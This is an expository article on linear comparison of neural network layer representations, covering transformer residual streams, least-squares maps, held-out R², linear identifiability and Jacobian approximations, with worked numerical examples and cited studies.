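# Linear comparison of neural network representations across layers

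## What is being compared when two layers are compared?

A neural network computes its output in stages called layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, applies a function with parameters learned in training, and passes a new list to the next layer. Linear comparison methods relate the lists at two layers by matrix multiplication. They typically measure how well a single matrix, the same for every input, can turn the earlier layer's list into the later layer's. Researchers use the results to work out where a network transforms information and where it mostly carries it along, and engineers use them to skip or replace layers. Linear maps are the usual choice because they are easy to fit and analyse.

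### Layers and the matrix X

For each input, a layer produces a vector of numbers called activations. Each position in the vector is a unit, and the whole vector is the input's representation at that layer. In their survey of comparison methods, *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) write a network as a chain of functions, $f = f_L \circ \dots \circ f_1$, and collect one layer's representations in a matrix. For $n$ inputs and a layer $i$ with $d$ units, this matrix, $X_i$, has $n$ rows and $d$ columns. Each row holds one input's representation, and each column holds one unit's activations across all the inputs.

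Comparing layers $i$ and $j$ requires computing $X_i$ and $X_j$ on the same inputs in the same order, so that matching rows correspond to the same input. The columns need not correspond, because unit 5 at one layer of an ordinary network has no built-in relation to unit 5 at another, and the two layers may differ in width. In image networks, a layer usually holds a grid of vectors, one per location, and one common approach treats each location as a separate row.

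### The parts of a transformer

Most recent evidence comes from transformers, the architecture of current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a starting vector, the embedding, for each. From there on it keeps one running vector per token position, and every block of the network adds something to that vector. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running vector the residual stream. It is simply the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all earlier blocks. If $h_\ell(t)$ is the state at position $t$ after block $\ell$, then

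$$h_\ell(t) = h_{\ell-1}(t) + a_\ell(t) + m_\ell(t),$$

where $a_\ell$ comes from attention and $m_\ell$ from the feed-forward part. The sum $a_\ell + m_\ell$ is the block update.

Attention moves information between tokens. Each attention head computes weights over the current and earlier positions, then takes a weighted sum of linearly transformed vectors from those positions. The feed-forward part works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies the result by a second matrix.

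Normalisation rescales the vector before each of these parts receives it. The common version, LayerNorm, subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. The division makes LayerNorm nonlinear, but *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) notes that it can be treated as an affine map (a matrix plus a constant vector) when the standard deviation is held fixed. After the last block, the model normalises once more and multiplies by the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes the next-token probabilities as $\mathrm{softmax}(W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(h_L))$, where softmax turns scores into positive numbers that sum to one.

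The running sum gives every layer of a transformer the same width and, to some extent, the same coordinates, unlike the layers of ordinary networks. Jiang, Zhou and Zhu (2024) rely on this in *Tracing Representation Progression* when they measure the angle between a token's vectors at two layers without a map between them. The coordinates are arbitrary, since Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the stream and every matrix that touches it would not change the model's behaviour. But such a rotation turns all the layers together, so it does not change the relation between them.

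It also matters whether the earlier stream is compared with the later stream or with the block's update. Suppose the stream has variance 99 and a block adds an update of variance 1 that is uncorrelated with it. A linear map from the old stream to the new one then accounts for 99% of the variance, but a linear map from the old stream to the update accounts for none. The 99% figure is therefore not evidence that the block is linear.

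### A computation, a fitted map and a score

Three quite different things can pass for "the relation" between layers $i$ and $j$.

One is the computation the network performs. In an ordinary network, this is the function $f_j \circ \dots \circ f_{i+1}$, which maps the earlier representation exactly to the later one. It is generally nonlinear and does not depend on the choice of test data.

Two layers can also be compared through a map fitted to examples. In *Jump to Conclusions*, Yom Din, Karidi and colleagues (2023) ran 9,000 Wikipedia sentences through a 48-block version of the language model GPT-2 and recorded the state at every layer for one random position in each sentence. For each pair of layers, they then found the matrix that best turned the earlier states into the later ones. This matrix depends on the data as well as the network, so other texts would give a different matrix even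 though the network's own computation would be the same. A good fit also doesn't require one layer to feed into the other. In *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021) fitted maps between matching layers of two separate image networks trained from different random starts.

The last is a similarity score, a formula that takes $X_i$ and $X_j$ and returns a single number rather than a prediction. If the formula ignores rotations, for example, it gives a perfect score to two layers when one is a rotated copy of the other, even if they differ in every entry. Csiszárik and colleagues cut a network at a layer into a representation map, from the input to the layer, and a task map, from the layer to the output. A score computed from activations alone ignores the task map, so it doesn't measure whether the later layers could use those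 activations.

In a transformer, the computation between two layers and the map fitted between them take different inputs. A block acts on the whole sequence. Its feed-forward part processes each position separately, while its attention draws on the current position and all preceding ones (*Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, 2026). So the state of token $t$ at layer $j$ depends on the states of tokens $1, \dots, t$ at layer $i$, but the fitted map gets only the state of token $t$ at layer $i$.

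Leaving aside information about position, the word "bank" has the same embedding in a sentence about a river as in one about money. Later blocks use the surrounding words to separate the two uses. Suppose a unit at layer $j$ has the value $+1$ in river sentences and $-1$ in money sentences, and the two kinds of sentence are equally common. No function of the embedding alone, linear or otherwise, can output both values. The best guess is always 0, which explains none of the variance, although the network computes the unit without error. The loss from ignoring context should usually be smaller between deeper layers, because by then attention has already mixed some context into the token's own state.

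A token's state also influences later tokens. According to *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a small change to the state at position $t$ shifts the final states at position $t$ and at every later position. A map from a token's state at one layer to the same token's state at another omits the effects on later tokens.

### Kinds of linear map

Let $h$ be a representation at layer $i$ and $y$ the matching one at layer $j$, both column vectors. A linear map has the form $y = Wh$ for a fixed matrix $W$, and an affine map adds a constant vector, $y = Wh + b$. "Linear" usually covers both. The constant matters when a layer's activations have a mean far from zero, because a purely linear map must send the zero vector to the zero vector.

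Narrower classes put conditions on $W$. An orthogonal map satisfies $W^\top W = I$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. It can rotate, reflect or reorder the coordinates, but it leaves all lengths and angles as they were. The quarter turn

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & -1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

sends $(3,4)$ to $(-4,3)$, and both vectors have length 5. A map of rank $k$ squeezes its input through $k$ numbers and builds the output from those. The matrix with 1 in all four places has rank 1. It sends both $(3,4)$ and $(4,3)$ to $(7,7)$, and nothing further on could tell them apart again.

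These restrictions make a good fit more informative. If an orthogonal map fits well, the later layer has kept the geometry of the earlier one. If a map of rank 10 fits as well as an unrestricted one, ten directions carry almost everything that is linearly predictable. Csiszárik and colleagues list closed formulas for the best map in each class. The orthogonal case is called the Procrustes problem, and its solution is to multiply $X_i$ on the right by $UV^\top$, where $X_i^\top X_j = USV^\top$ is the singular value decomposition (a factorisation into two orthogonal matrices and a diagonal one).

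### The least-squares map

With no restriction on $W$, the standard choice is the affine map with the smallest mean squared error, that is, the $W$ and $b$ that minimise the average of $\|y - Wh - b\|^2$ over the data. The solution is

$$W = \mathrm{Cov}(y,h)\,\mathrm{Cov}(h)^{-1}, \qquad b = E[y] - W\,E[h].$$

Here $E$ is the average over inputs. $\mathrm{Cov}(h)$ is the covariance matrix of the early layer, whose entry in row $p$ and column $q$ is the average product of the deviations of units $p$ and $q$ from their means. $\mathrm{Cov}(y,h)$ contains the same averages for pairs of one later unit and one early unit. Multiplying by the inverse of $\mathrm{Cov}(h)$ accounts for correlations between early units, so that information shared by two of them is not counted twice in the prediction. The constant $b$ makes the average prediction equal the average target.

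The formula follows from the fact that, at the minimum, the errors must have zero covariance with every unit of $h$, since otherwise a small change to $W$ would reduce them further. So $\mathrm{Cov}(y - Wh,\,h) = 0$, which gives $\mathrm{Cov}(y,h) = W\,\mathrm{Cov}(h)$, and multiplying on the right by $\mathrm{Cov}(h)^{-1}$ gives $W$. *Lectures on Probability Theory* (2020) derives the same result by treating the prediction as the projection of the target onto the space of all affine functions of $h$.

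Here is a case small enough to do by hand. Layer $i$ has two units, $u$ and $v$. One unit of layer $j$ carries $u$ forward and adds a nonlinear update:

$$y = u + \max(0,\; u + v - 4).$$

| $u$ | $v$ | $y$ | prediction | error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 2.5 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 4 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 3.5 | 0.5 |

The means of $u$, $v$ and $y$ are 1, 2 and 1.5. The variances of $u$ and $v$ are 1 and 4, and their covariance is 0, so $\mathrm{Cov}(h)^{-1}$ is diagonal with entries 1 and ¼. The covariances of $y$ with $u$ and $v$ are 1.5 and 1. Therefore $W = (1.5,\ 0.25)$ and $b = 1.5 - 1.5 \cdot 1 - 0.25 \cdot 2 = -0.5$, which give the predictions in the table. The fitted weight on $u$ is 1.5, although the network carries $u$ forward with weight 1. Fitted coefficients summarise behaviour over a dataset, so they need not match the network's own weights.

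In real models the inverse can cause trouble. In *How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?*, Whipp (2026) fitted affine maps from a feed-forward block's input to its output. For the second block of a small GPT-2, the formula gave a map that explained 95% of the variance on fresh data, while a linear layer trained by gradient descent for 3,000 steps reached about 25%. The gap was due to slow training, not nonlinearity. The input activations vary about 30 million times more in some directions than in others, and gradient descent is very slow along the directions with little variation. Whipp estimates that it needed about 50,000 steps. A low figure from a trained linear map may therefore only mean that training stopped too early.

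### R² and held-out data

The usual grade for a fit is $R^2$, the share of the target's variance that the map predicts:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum \|y - \hat y\|^2}{\sum \|y - \bar y\|^2},$$

with $\hat y$ the prediction and $\bar y$ the mean of the targets. In the table the squared errors add up to 1 and the squared deviations of $y$ from its mean to 11, so $R^2 = 1 - 1/11 \approx 0.91$.

That number is too high, because the map was fitted to the same four points. Chernozhukov, Hansen and colleagues (2024), in *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI*, illustrate the problem with a target that is pure noise. With as many predictors as examples, $R^2$ on the fitting data is typically 1. With half as many, it is about 0.5, and with a twentieth as many, about 0.05. Layers are wide enough for this to matter. The GPT-2 model that Yom Din and colleagues used has 1,600 units per layer, so with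 9,000 examples, a pure-noise target would give an $R^2$ of around 0.18. They used the standard remedy, held-out $R^2$, which is computed on examples that played no part in the fit, in their case 3,000 further sentences.

It can go below zero, and *Represented Is Not Computed* (2026) gives the standard reading of a negative value: the predictions are worse than the mean of the held-out targets would be. The toy map can show both outcomes. Test it on $(u,v) = (1,2)$ and $(3,4)$. The true values are 1 and 6, the predictions 1.5 and 5, and held-out $R^2$ is $1 - 1.25/12.5 = 0.9$. Now test it on $(1,2)$ and $(2,2)$ instead. The true values are 1 and 2, the predictions 1.5 and 3, and $R^2$ is $1 - 1.25/0.5 = -1.5$. The total squared error is 1.25 both times. What changed is how much the targets vary, so an $R^2$ means little without the data it came from. (Two test points are far too few for anything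 except arithmetic.)

When the target has many units, there are also different ways to combine them into one score. If the toy layer has a second unit equal to $10v$, which the map predicts perfectly, averaging the two units' scores on the fitting data gives about 0.95. Pooling all the variance first, as the formula above does, gives 0.9994, because the second unit varies so much more that the first barely counts. Yom Din and colleagues average over units, whereas Whipp pools the variance and also reports the median unit's score. The choice matters in practice because one output unit in the GPT-2 block above has roughly 100 times the variance of the median unit.

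Whatever the map misses is the unexplained remainder, and it has two possible sources. Let $g(h) = E[y \mid h]$ be the average later state among all cases that share the same earlier state $h$. This is the best prediction that any function of $h$ can make, and as *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) stresses, it generally differs from the best linear one. Chernozhukov and colleagues give the decomposition, here in the notation of layers:

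$$E\|y - Wh - b\|^2 = E\|g(h) - Wh - b\|^2 + E\|y - g(h)\|^2.$$

The first term on the right is curvature, the error from fitting a linear map to a nonlinear function. The second is variation in $y$ that $h$ does not determine. The remainder is all curvature in the toy network, where $u$ and $v$ fix $y$ completely, and all variation from context in the "bank" example. A held-out $R^2$ between two transformer layers reflects only the sum of the two terms, so a low value does not by itself show that the blocks in between are strongly nonlinear. To start separating the terms, one can fit a flexible nonlinear predictor to the same pairs. Any improvement over the linear map on held-out data must come from curvature.

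## Why use linear maps as the baseline?

There are good reasons to use a linear map as the baseline when comparing layers, meaning the simple description that a more complicated one has to improve on. None of these reasons shows that layers are linearly related.

### The next layer starts with a matrix

Almost everything a network does with a representation begins with a matrix multiplication. In a transformer block, attention and the feed-forward part both begin this way after normalisation. So the next layer can immediately use whatever a linear map can extract from the current one.

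Suppose $h_j = A h_i$ for an invertible matrix $A$. If a layer computes $M h_j$, a layer applied to $h_i$ could compute the same numbers with the matrix $MA$. Linear layers can therefore compute the same set of weighted sums from either representation. If $h_j$ instead contained the cubes of the entries of $h_i$, it would hold the same information, but a weighted sum of the cubes is generally not a weighted sum of the original entries.

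Vompa and Tammet (2026), in *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers*, apply this argument to logic. They posit without proof that a network that checks whether a rule's premises hold needs those premises' truth values in a linearly accessible form.

The argument applies only at the point where the network uses the information. A network could store something in nonlinear form at layer 5, convert it to linear form at layer 6 and use it at layer 7. The argument also concerns what later layers can extract from $h_j$, so it gives no reason to expect $h_j$ itself to be a linear function of $h_i$, which is what a fitted linear map tests.

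### Coordinates can change while content stays

Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020) note in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* that swapping two neurons in a hidden layer, along with their connections, doesn't change the function the network computes. The swap does exchange two entries in every vector at that layer, so comparing representations entry by entry may find differences that don't affect the output.

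The cosine similarity between two layers can be 0 even when a linear map converts one exactly into the other. Suppose layer $i$ holds $(a, b)$ and layer $j$ holds the same vector rotated by 90 degrees, $(-b, a)$. Their dot product is $-ab + ba = 0$, so their cosine similarity is 0 for every nonzero input. But the rotation is itself a linear map, so a linear fit from one layer to the other gives an $R^2$ of 1.

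Matching units one to one works when two units, $a$ and $b$, are rotated by 90 degrees, since each new unit is an old one up to sign. It fails for a 45-degree rotation, where the first new unit is $(a-b)/\sqrt{2}$. If $a$ and $b$ are independent with equal variance, its correlation is 0.71 with $a$ and −0.71 with $b$, so the best single match explains half its variance. If a rotation spreads each unit evenly over 100 others, the best match explains only 1%. A linear map recovers the new units exactly in both cases.

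In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) measured how well real units match between separately trained networks. They compared the same layer in each network, not two depths of one network. Their four image classifiers had the same architecture but different random starts, and all reached about 58.7% accuracy on ImageNet. They computed the correlation between each pair of units in two networks over the validation images. They then paired the units in two ways, one allowing several units to share a partner and one strictly one to one.

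Researchers have trained linear maps from one network's layer to another's with a penalty on the size of the weights. The penalty pushes most weights to zero, so the map predicts each unit in one network from only a few units in the other.

| Convolutional layer | Units with no match above 0.5 | Error of linear map, no penalty | Error, best penalty | Error, strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
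| 1 | 17% | 0.170 | 0.162 | 0.517 |
| 2 | 37% | 0.372 | 0.337 | 0.514 |
| 3 | 63% | 0.434 | 0.383 | 0.496 |
| 4 | 92% | 0.478 | 0.423 | 0.488 |
| 5 | 75% | 0.484 | 0.436 | 0.477 |

In the first two layers, sparse maps did nearly as well as dense ones. An average of 4.7 units predicted a first-layer unit with an error of 0.235, and an average of 2.5 units predicted a second-layer unit with an error of 0.392. Li and colleagues conclude that small groups of units in the two networks span similar subspaces, though the individual units differ. For example, one network might represent faces with six units and the other with five, which leaves one unit without a one-to-one match however similar the networks are.

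The results for the deeper layers are harder to interpret. Their errors are close to those under the strongest penalty, which suggests that the linear maps predicted little. But a moderate penalty lowered the error at every layer, which shouldn't happen on the fitting data if the unpenalised map is the true least-squares solution. Either the maps overfitted or, as in Whipp's GPT-2 example, gradient descent had not converged. Li and colleagues mention poor optimisation as a possible cause. So these figures are weak evidence that the deeper layers of two networks differ by more than a linear map.

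### A ladder of allowed maps

Every comparison has to decide which differences to ignore. The choices form a ladder in which each rung includes all the maps above it.

| Allowed map | Differences it ignores | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | None | Both layers use the same coordinates |
| Permutation | Order of the units | Individual units carry the content |
| Rotation or reflection | Choice of axes | Lengths and angles carry the content |
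| Any linear map | Also stretching and mixing | Content is whatever weighted sums can extract |
| Any function | Any recoding | Content is information in any form |

Allowing a more general class of maps can't worsen the best fit on a given dataset, so it helps to report the fit for several classes and see where it improves. If two layers' representations differ only by a 90-degree rotation, the fit improves when the identity is replaced by a rotation. The identity is a more sensible first test in a transformer than elsewhere, because the residual stream gives all layers shared coordinates.

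A general linear map, unlike a rotation, can absorb scale and reshape covariance, which *Modulating Cross-Modal Convergence with Single-Stimulus, Intra-Modal Dispersion* (2026) calls undesirable when the aim is to define a distance between representations. Suppose layer $i$ holds $(10a,\ 0.1b)$ and layer $j$ holds $(0.1a,\ 10b)$, where $a$ and $b$ are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. A linear map from layer $i$ to layer $j$ fits perfectly by shrinking the first unit and enlarging the second. The best rotation, even with an overall scale factor, explains less than 0.1% of the variance. The layers hold the same information, but $a$ dominates layer $i$ and $b$ dominates layer $j$, and whether that counts as a difference depends on the research question.

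Unlike permutations and rotations, linear maps can also discard information. Suppose layer $i$ holds $(a, b)$, where $a$ and $b$ are uncorrelated and have equal variance, and layer $j$ holds only $a$. A linear map from $i$ to $j$ is then exact, but the best linear map from $j$ to $i$ explains only half the variance in layer $i$. It is therefore necessary to specify which layer is being predicted from which when reporting a linear fit.

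*Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) proves that independent component analysis, which looks for statistically independent directions in the data, can in some settings nearly remove a leftover rotation between trained models. Only the order and signs of the units then remain undetermined.

### A unique best fit

The least-squares map is also easy to reproduce. When the early layer's covariance matrix is invertible, exactly one affine map minimises the squared error, so anyone with the same data will get the same map from the formula. If some units are exact linear combinations of others, more than one matrix minimises the error, but they all give the same predictions on the fitting data. By contrast, the score of a neural network trained to map one layer to another depends on its size, its starting weights and how long it is trained.

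The least-squares formula works for any model that is linear in its coefficients, not only for linear maps. For example, one could add the products of pairs of units as extra inputs and solve for the best weights in the same way. Rotations have their own closed formula. Convenience therefore explains why people try linear maps early, but it is little evidence that they are the right choice.

### Why not allow any function?

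If the map can be any function, comparing two layers of the same network is pointless because every pair would get the top score. The layers between $i$ and $j$ already compute the later representation from the earlier one, so a perfect map always exists, and it is also perfect on held-out data. In a transformer, this map would need the whole sequence of early states as input.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) show in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that the problem persists even when researchers intervene on the network. They study causal abstraction, a method for testing whether a network implements a given algorithm. The researcher uses an invertible map to recode a hidden state, so that some of the recoded numbers stand for a variable in the algorithm. The researcher then replaces those numbers with their values from a run on another input, undoes the recoding and runs the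 rest of the network. The score is the share of outputs that match the algorithm's output after the same replacement.

Sutter and colleagues prove that, if the recoding can be any invertible function, every algorithm for a task fits every network that solves the task. The proof assumes that

- the possible inputs are countable,
- different inputs never share a hidden state at any layer,
- suitable hidden states at each layer can produce every output,
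- the network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order.

Sutter and colleagues also tested language models of 31 to 410 million parameters from the Pythia family. The task was to name the recipient in a sentence where one of two named people gives something to the other. Only the two larger models learned it, but nonlinear maps could align the algorithm with models of every size, and they reached 100% on models with random weights. The 410-million model started to learn the task at around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer nonlinear map scored nearly perfectly from the start of training. Linear maps, which were orthogonal in this experiment, came close to a perfect score only once the model was fully trained. Restricting the maps to linear ones therefore made it possible to tell from the score whether a model had learned the task.

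The theorem, however, shows only that a map exists, not that anyone can learn it from limited data. The nonlinear maps did badly when the test sentences used names that were absent from training, so a demanding test set can expose some of the overfitting. Linear maps can overfit too, since they sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy. Sutter and colleagues are inclined to think the linear results reflect how the model really encodes information, but they say they cannot justify this formally. Researchers previously had much the same dispute about how powerful a probe should be.

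### What the unexplained remainder marks

If a linear map removes mere changes of coordinates, it is tempting to treat the unexplained remainder as the nonlinear work of the layers in between. Some nonlinear work does show up this way. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be independent signs, each $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and let layer $j$ compute $y = x_1 x_2$. Then

$$\mathrm{Cov}(y, x_1) = E[x_1^2 x_2] = E[x_2] = 0,$$

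and the covariance with $x_2$ is 0 for the same reason. The best affine map ignores both inputs and always predicts 0, so $R^2$ is 0 even though the inputs determine the output completely.

The size of the remainder is a poor measure of the amount of work, however. Two simple nonlinear units are enough for the product, because $x_1x_2 = |x_1 + x_2| - 1$ and $|s| = \max(0, s) + \max(0, -s)$. Compare this with a logical AND, which is 1 if both signs are positive and 0 otherwise. One nonlinear unit computes it, $\max(0, (x_1+x_2)/2)$, and it equals

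$$\tfrac14\,(1 + x_1 + x_2 + x_1x_2).$$

The best affine map reproduces every term except the last. The three varying terms are uncorrelated and have equal variance, so $R^2$ is 2/3. Both computations are nonlinear, but the remainder contains all of the variance for one and a third for the other. The remainder can therefore underestimate the nonlinear computation, and in a transformer it can also overestimate it because of variation from context.

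### Features that are not single directions

A linear map might miss real structure if networks use nonlinear features. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) describe the best-known candidates for such features in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*. They used sparse autoencoders, which rebuild each hidden state from a few directions in a large dictionary, and looked for clusters of similar directions. In the language models GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, they found planes in which the days of the week or the months lie on a circle in calendar order.

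Two larger models appear to use these circles. Engels and colleagues asked them questions such as which day is two days after Monday. Mistral 7B solved 31 of 49 weekday problems and Llama 3 8B solved 29. The researchers then moved the hidden state to another day's position on the circle and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the entire state.

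A linear map can carry a circular feature from one layer to another, because a matrix can map the whole plane that contains the circle. Engels and colleagues call such features linear in the sense that each lies in a low-dimensional subspace, and nonlinear only in the sense that the subspace has more than one dimension.

Computing with a circle is another matter. Suppose an early layer holds the starting day at angle $\alpha$ and the number of days to add at angle $\beta$, each as a cosine and a sine, and a later layer holds the answer at angle $\alpha + \beta$. Its first coordinate is

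$$\cos(\alpha + \beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta.$$

Each term is a product of one number from the day and one from the duration, as in the example with signs. Over all 49 combinations, the best affine map again has an $R^2$ of 0. But the same computation looks entirely linear if every example in the dataset adds two days, because $\beta$ is then constant and the later layer is a rotation of the earlier one, which gives an $R^2$ of 1.

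Engels and colleagues found that phrases such as "very early on Monday" moved the state towards the previous day, as if the circle of days represented continuous time. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) disputes that interpretation. In Llama-3.1-8B, clock times moved the state by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved it about as much as clock times did. Pushing the state along the circle also had almost no effect on the hour the model predicted.

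Gupta and colleagues then moved the state around the circle at layer 2 and measured the response at layer 28. The response was weak near each of the seven days and strong in between, whereas a linear map would be equally sensitive everywhere, so the computation between those layers is nonlinear along the circle. But natural text produces states that cluster at the seven days. A linear map fitted to ordinary text could match those clusters well without any data from the gaps, where the nonlinearity shows.

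### What linear identifiability proves

Roeder and colleagues supply a theorem that people sometimes cite in support of linear comparison. It covers models whose output probabilities have the form

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp\left(f(x)^\top g(y)\right)}{\sum_{y'} \exp\left(f(x)^\top g(y')\right)}.$$

In a language model, $f(x)$ is the final representation of the text so far and $g(y)$ is the unembedding vector of token $y$. Suppose two such models, $(f, g)$ and $(f', g')$, give exactly the same probabilities for every input. Dividing the probabilities of two tokens $y_A$ and $y_B$ cancels the denominator, and taking logarithms gives

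$$\left(g'(y_A) - g'(y_B)\right)^\top f'(x) = \left(g(y_A) - g(y_B)\right)^\top f(x).$$

If the representations have $M$ units, writing this equation for $M$ pairs of tokens and stacking the differences as the columns of two matrices, $L$ and $L'$, gives $L'^\top f'(x) = L^\top f(x)$. When both matrices are invertible, $f'(x) = A f(x)$, where $A$ is an invertible matrix that is the same for every input. This requires at least $M + 1$ possible outputs with sufficiently varied vectors, which Roeder and colleagues call the diversity condition.

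The theorem concerns the final representations of two trained networks. It doesn't apply to two layers of the same network, because applying the unembedding to a middle layer generally gives different probabilities from applying it to the final layer. To use the theorem there, one would need an output matrix for the middle layer that reproduced the final predictions exactly. The blocks between the two layers would then be unnecessary for making those predictions.

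Exact equality is an idealisation even across networks. *Ventriloquist LLMs* (2026), which aligns late layers of separate language models with linear maps, notes that the match may be only approximate when the theorem's conditions differ. *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process* (2024) stresses that the theorem relates one learned representation to another, not to the true factors behind the data.

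### Removing a rotation to follow deduction

Vompa and Tammet use the baseline to separate changes of coordinates from steps of reasoning. They trained small transformers to decide whether a statement was provable from facts and rules of the form "if A and B, then C". The input embeddings included vectors marking each token's role, such as fact or premise. In an eight-layer model, the cosine similarity between the hidden states and these role vectors fell with depth, which might suggest that the role information was fading.

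To test this, they fitted an orthogonal matrix $R$ for each layer, choosing it to minimise

$$\left\| H^{(\ell)} R - H^{(\ell^*)} \right\|_F,$$

where $H^{(\ell)}$ contains the states at layer $\ell$ and $H^{(\ell^*)}$ those at a target layer, and the norm is the square root of the sum of squared entries. After they rotated the states back to the input's coordinates, much of the lost similarity returned.

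They then rotated the middle states into the final layer's coordinates and applied the model's output vectors for "provable" and "unprovable" to trace its confidence from layer to layer. When every rule had one premise, confidence settled after about $\log_2 \delta$ layers, where $\delta$ is the number of successive rounds of deduction a problem requires. That fits a strategy of merging rules, in which "A implies B" and "B implies C" become "A implies C", halving the chain's length at each layer. With three premises per rule, confidence settled only at around layer $\delta$, which fits one round of deduction per layer.

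The method assumes that logical properties are linearly decodable, that deduction is nonlinear, and that facts remain facts throughout the network. The rotation is the same for every problem, so it can't perform a deduction that varies between problems, and removing it seems reasonably safe. The remainder is not purely nonlinear, because it includes stretching and information that attention brings in from other tokens. The fit may also pick up middle-layer directions that merely correlate with the answer. Vompa and Tammet reduced this risk by training on pairs of nearly identical problems with opposite answers. Their models are small and their data is synthetic. They conclude from the traces that a model need not rely on a single algorithm.

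## How far does a smooth function stay close to its linear approximation?

The blocks of most current language models are smooth functions, so each is approximately linear near any given input. This is another reason to use linear maps to compare representations, but it doesn't by itself justify using one matrix for a whole dataset, whose representations can lie far apart.

### The first-order approximation

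Let $f$ be the function that takes the representation at one layer to the representation at a later one. Its Jacobian at $h$, written $J$, is the matrix whose entry in row $p$ and column $q$ is the rate at which output unit $p$ changes with input unit $q$. For a small change $d$, the first-order Taylor approximation is

$$f(h + d) \approx f(h) + J d.$$

Its accuracy depends on how fast the Jacobian changes. Measure the size of a matrix by the most it can stretch a vector of length 1. If moving a distance $r$ changes the Jacobian by at most $Mr$, then

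$$\|f(h+d) - f(h) - Jd\| \le \frac{M}{2}\,\|d\|^2.$$

The bound comes from adding up the errors along the straight path from $h$ to $h+d$. After a fraction $s$ of the path, the Jacobian differs from $J$ by at most $Ms\|d\|$, and the average of $s$ over the path is ½.

For example, $\tanh$ is an S-shaped function that stays between −1 and 1. At 0.5, its value is 0.462 and its slope is 0.786. Its slope never changes faster than 0.77 per unit of input, so $M = 0.77$.

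| Step | True value | Linear approximation | Error | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5370 | 0.5408 | 0.0037 | 0.0038 |
| 0.5 | 0.7616 | 0.8553 | 0.0937 | 0.0962 |
| 1 | 0.9051 | 1.2486 | 0.3434 | 0.3849 |

A step ten times as long gives an error more than 90 times as large. As a share of the true change in $\tanh$, the error grows from 5% to 78%. For the longest step, the approximation gives a value outside the range of $\tanh$.

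For a large model, nobody has a useful value of $M$. *Every Token Leaves a Ripple in the Stream of Thought* (2026) states bounds of this kind for the log-probability of an answer as a function of one state in the residual stream, but it treats the required smoothness as a working assumption, and its practical method uses only first derivatives. Measuring the error directly is more informative. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) compares a transformer layer's actual response to a perturbation with the response that its Jacobian predicts. The error was consistently around 5% when the scale factor of the perturbation was below 0.1, though this result covers only one layer and small changes.

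### Jacobians multiply across layers

An ordinary layer multiplies its input by a matrix $W$, adds a constant vector and applies an activation function to each entry of the result. Its Jacobian is $DW$, where $D$ is a diagonal matrix containing the slopes of the activation function at those entries. By the chain rule, the Jacobian of several layers is the product of their Jacobians, with the last layer's on the left.

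Moon (2025), in *From Black-Box to White-Box*, computes the Jacobians for a network with one input and two hidden layers of two units. The activation function is Swish, $x \cdot \mathrm{sigmoid}(x)$, where the sigmoid rises smoothly from 0 to 1. At an input of 0.5, the first layer's Jacobian is $(0.740, -0.238)$. Multiplying by the second layer's Jacobian gives $(0.464, 0.073)$, so raising the input by 0.01 raises the second layer's units by about 0.0046 and 0.0007. These numbers are specific to that input. At an input of −2, the slope of the first unit in the first layer would be −0.09 instead of 0.740, so the unit would respond weakly and in the opposite direction.

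For a residual block, $h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + F_\ell(h_{\ell-1})$. The derivative of the first term is the identity matrix, so the block's Jacobian is $I + F'_\ell$, where $F'_\ell$ is the Jacobian of the block update. From layer $i$ to layer $j$ the product is

$$J_{i \to j} = (I + F'_j)(I + F'_{j-1}) \cdots (I + F'_{i+1}).$$

Each factor depends on the state the input has reached at that depth. For two blocks, the product expands to $I + F'_1 + F'_2 + F'_2F'_1$. The last term is the second block's response to what the first block changed. Such terms add up over many blocks. If each of 32 blocks stretches the same direction by 10%, the total stretch is $1.1^{32} \approx 21$, whereas adding the 32 increases to the original length would give 4.2. Approximation errors also accumulate, because each linearised block receives a slightly wrong input from the blocks before it and adds an error of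 its own.

Because of attention, a transformer has a separate Jacobian for every pair of token positions. The Jacobian from a position to itself is still the product of the blocks' same-position Jacobians, because influence that moves to a later token can't return to an earlier one. However, these matrices depend on the other tokens through the attention weights.

### Networks that are exactly affine in pieces

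Many image networks use the ReLU activation, $\max(0, s)$, which passes positive numbers on unchanged and outputs zero otherwise. *Locally Linear Attributes of ReLU Neural Networks* (Sattelberg, Cavalieri and colleagues, 2020) explains that as long as no ReLU switches between these two cases, the whole network is a single affine map, because it applies a fixed sequence of matrices and constants. The inputs for which the same ReLUs output zero form a polytope, a region with flat sides, and the Jacobian is the same everywhere inside it.

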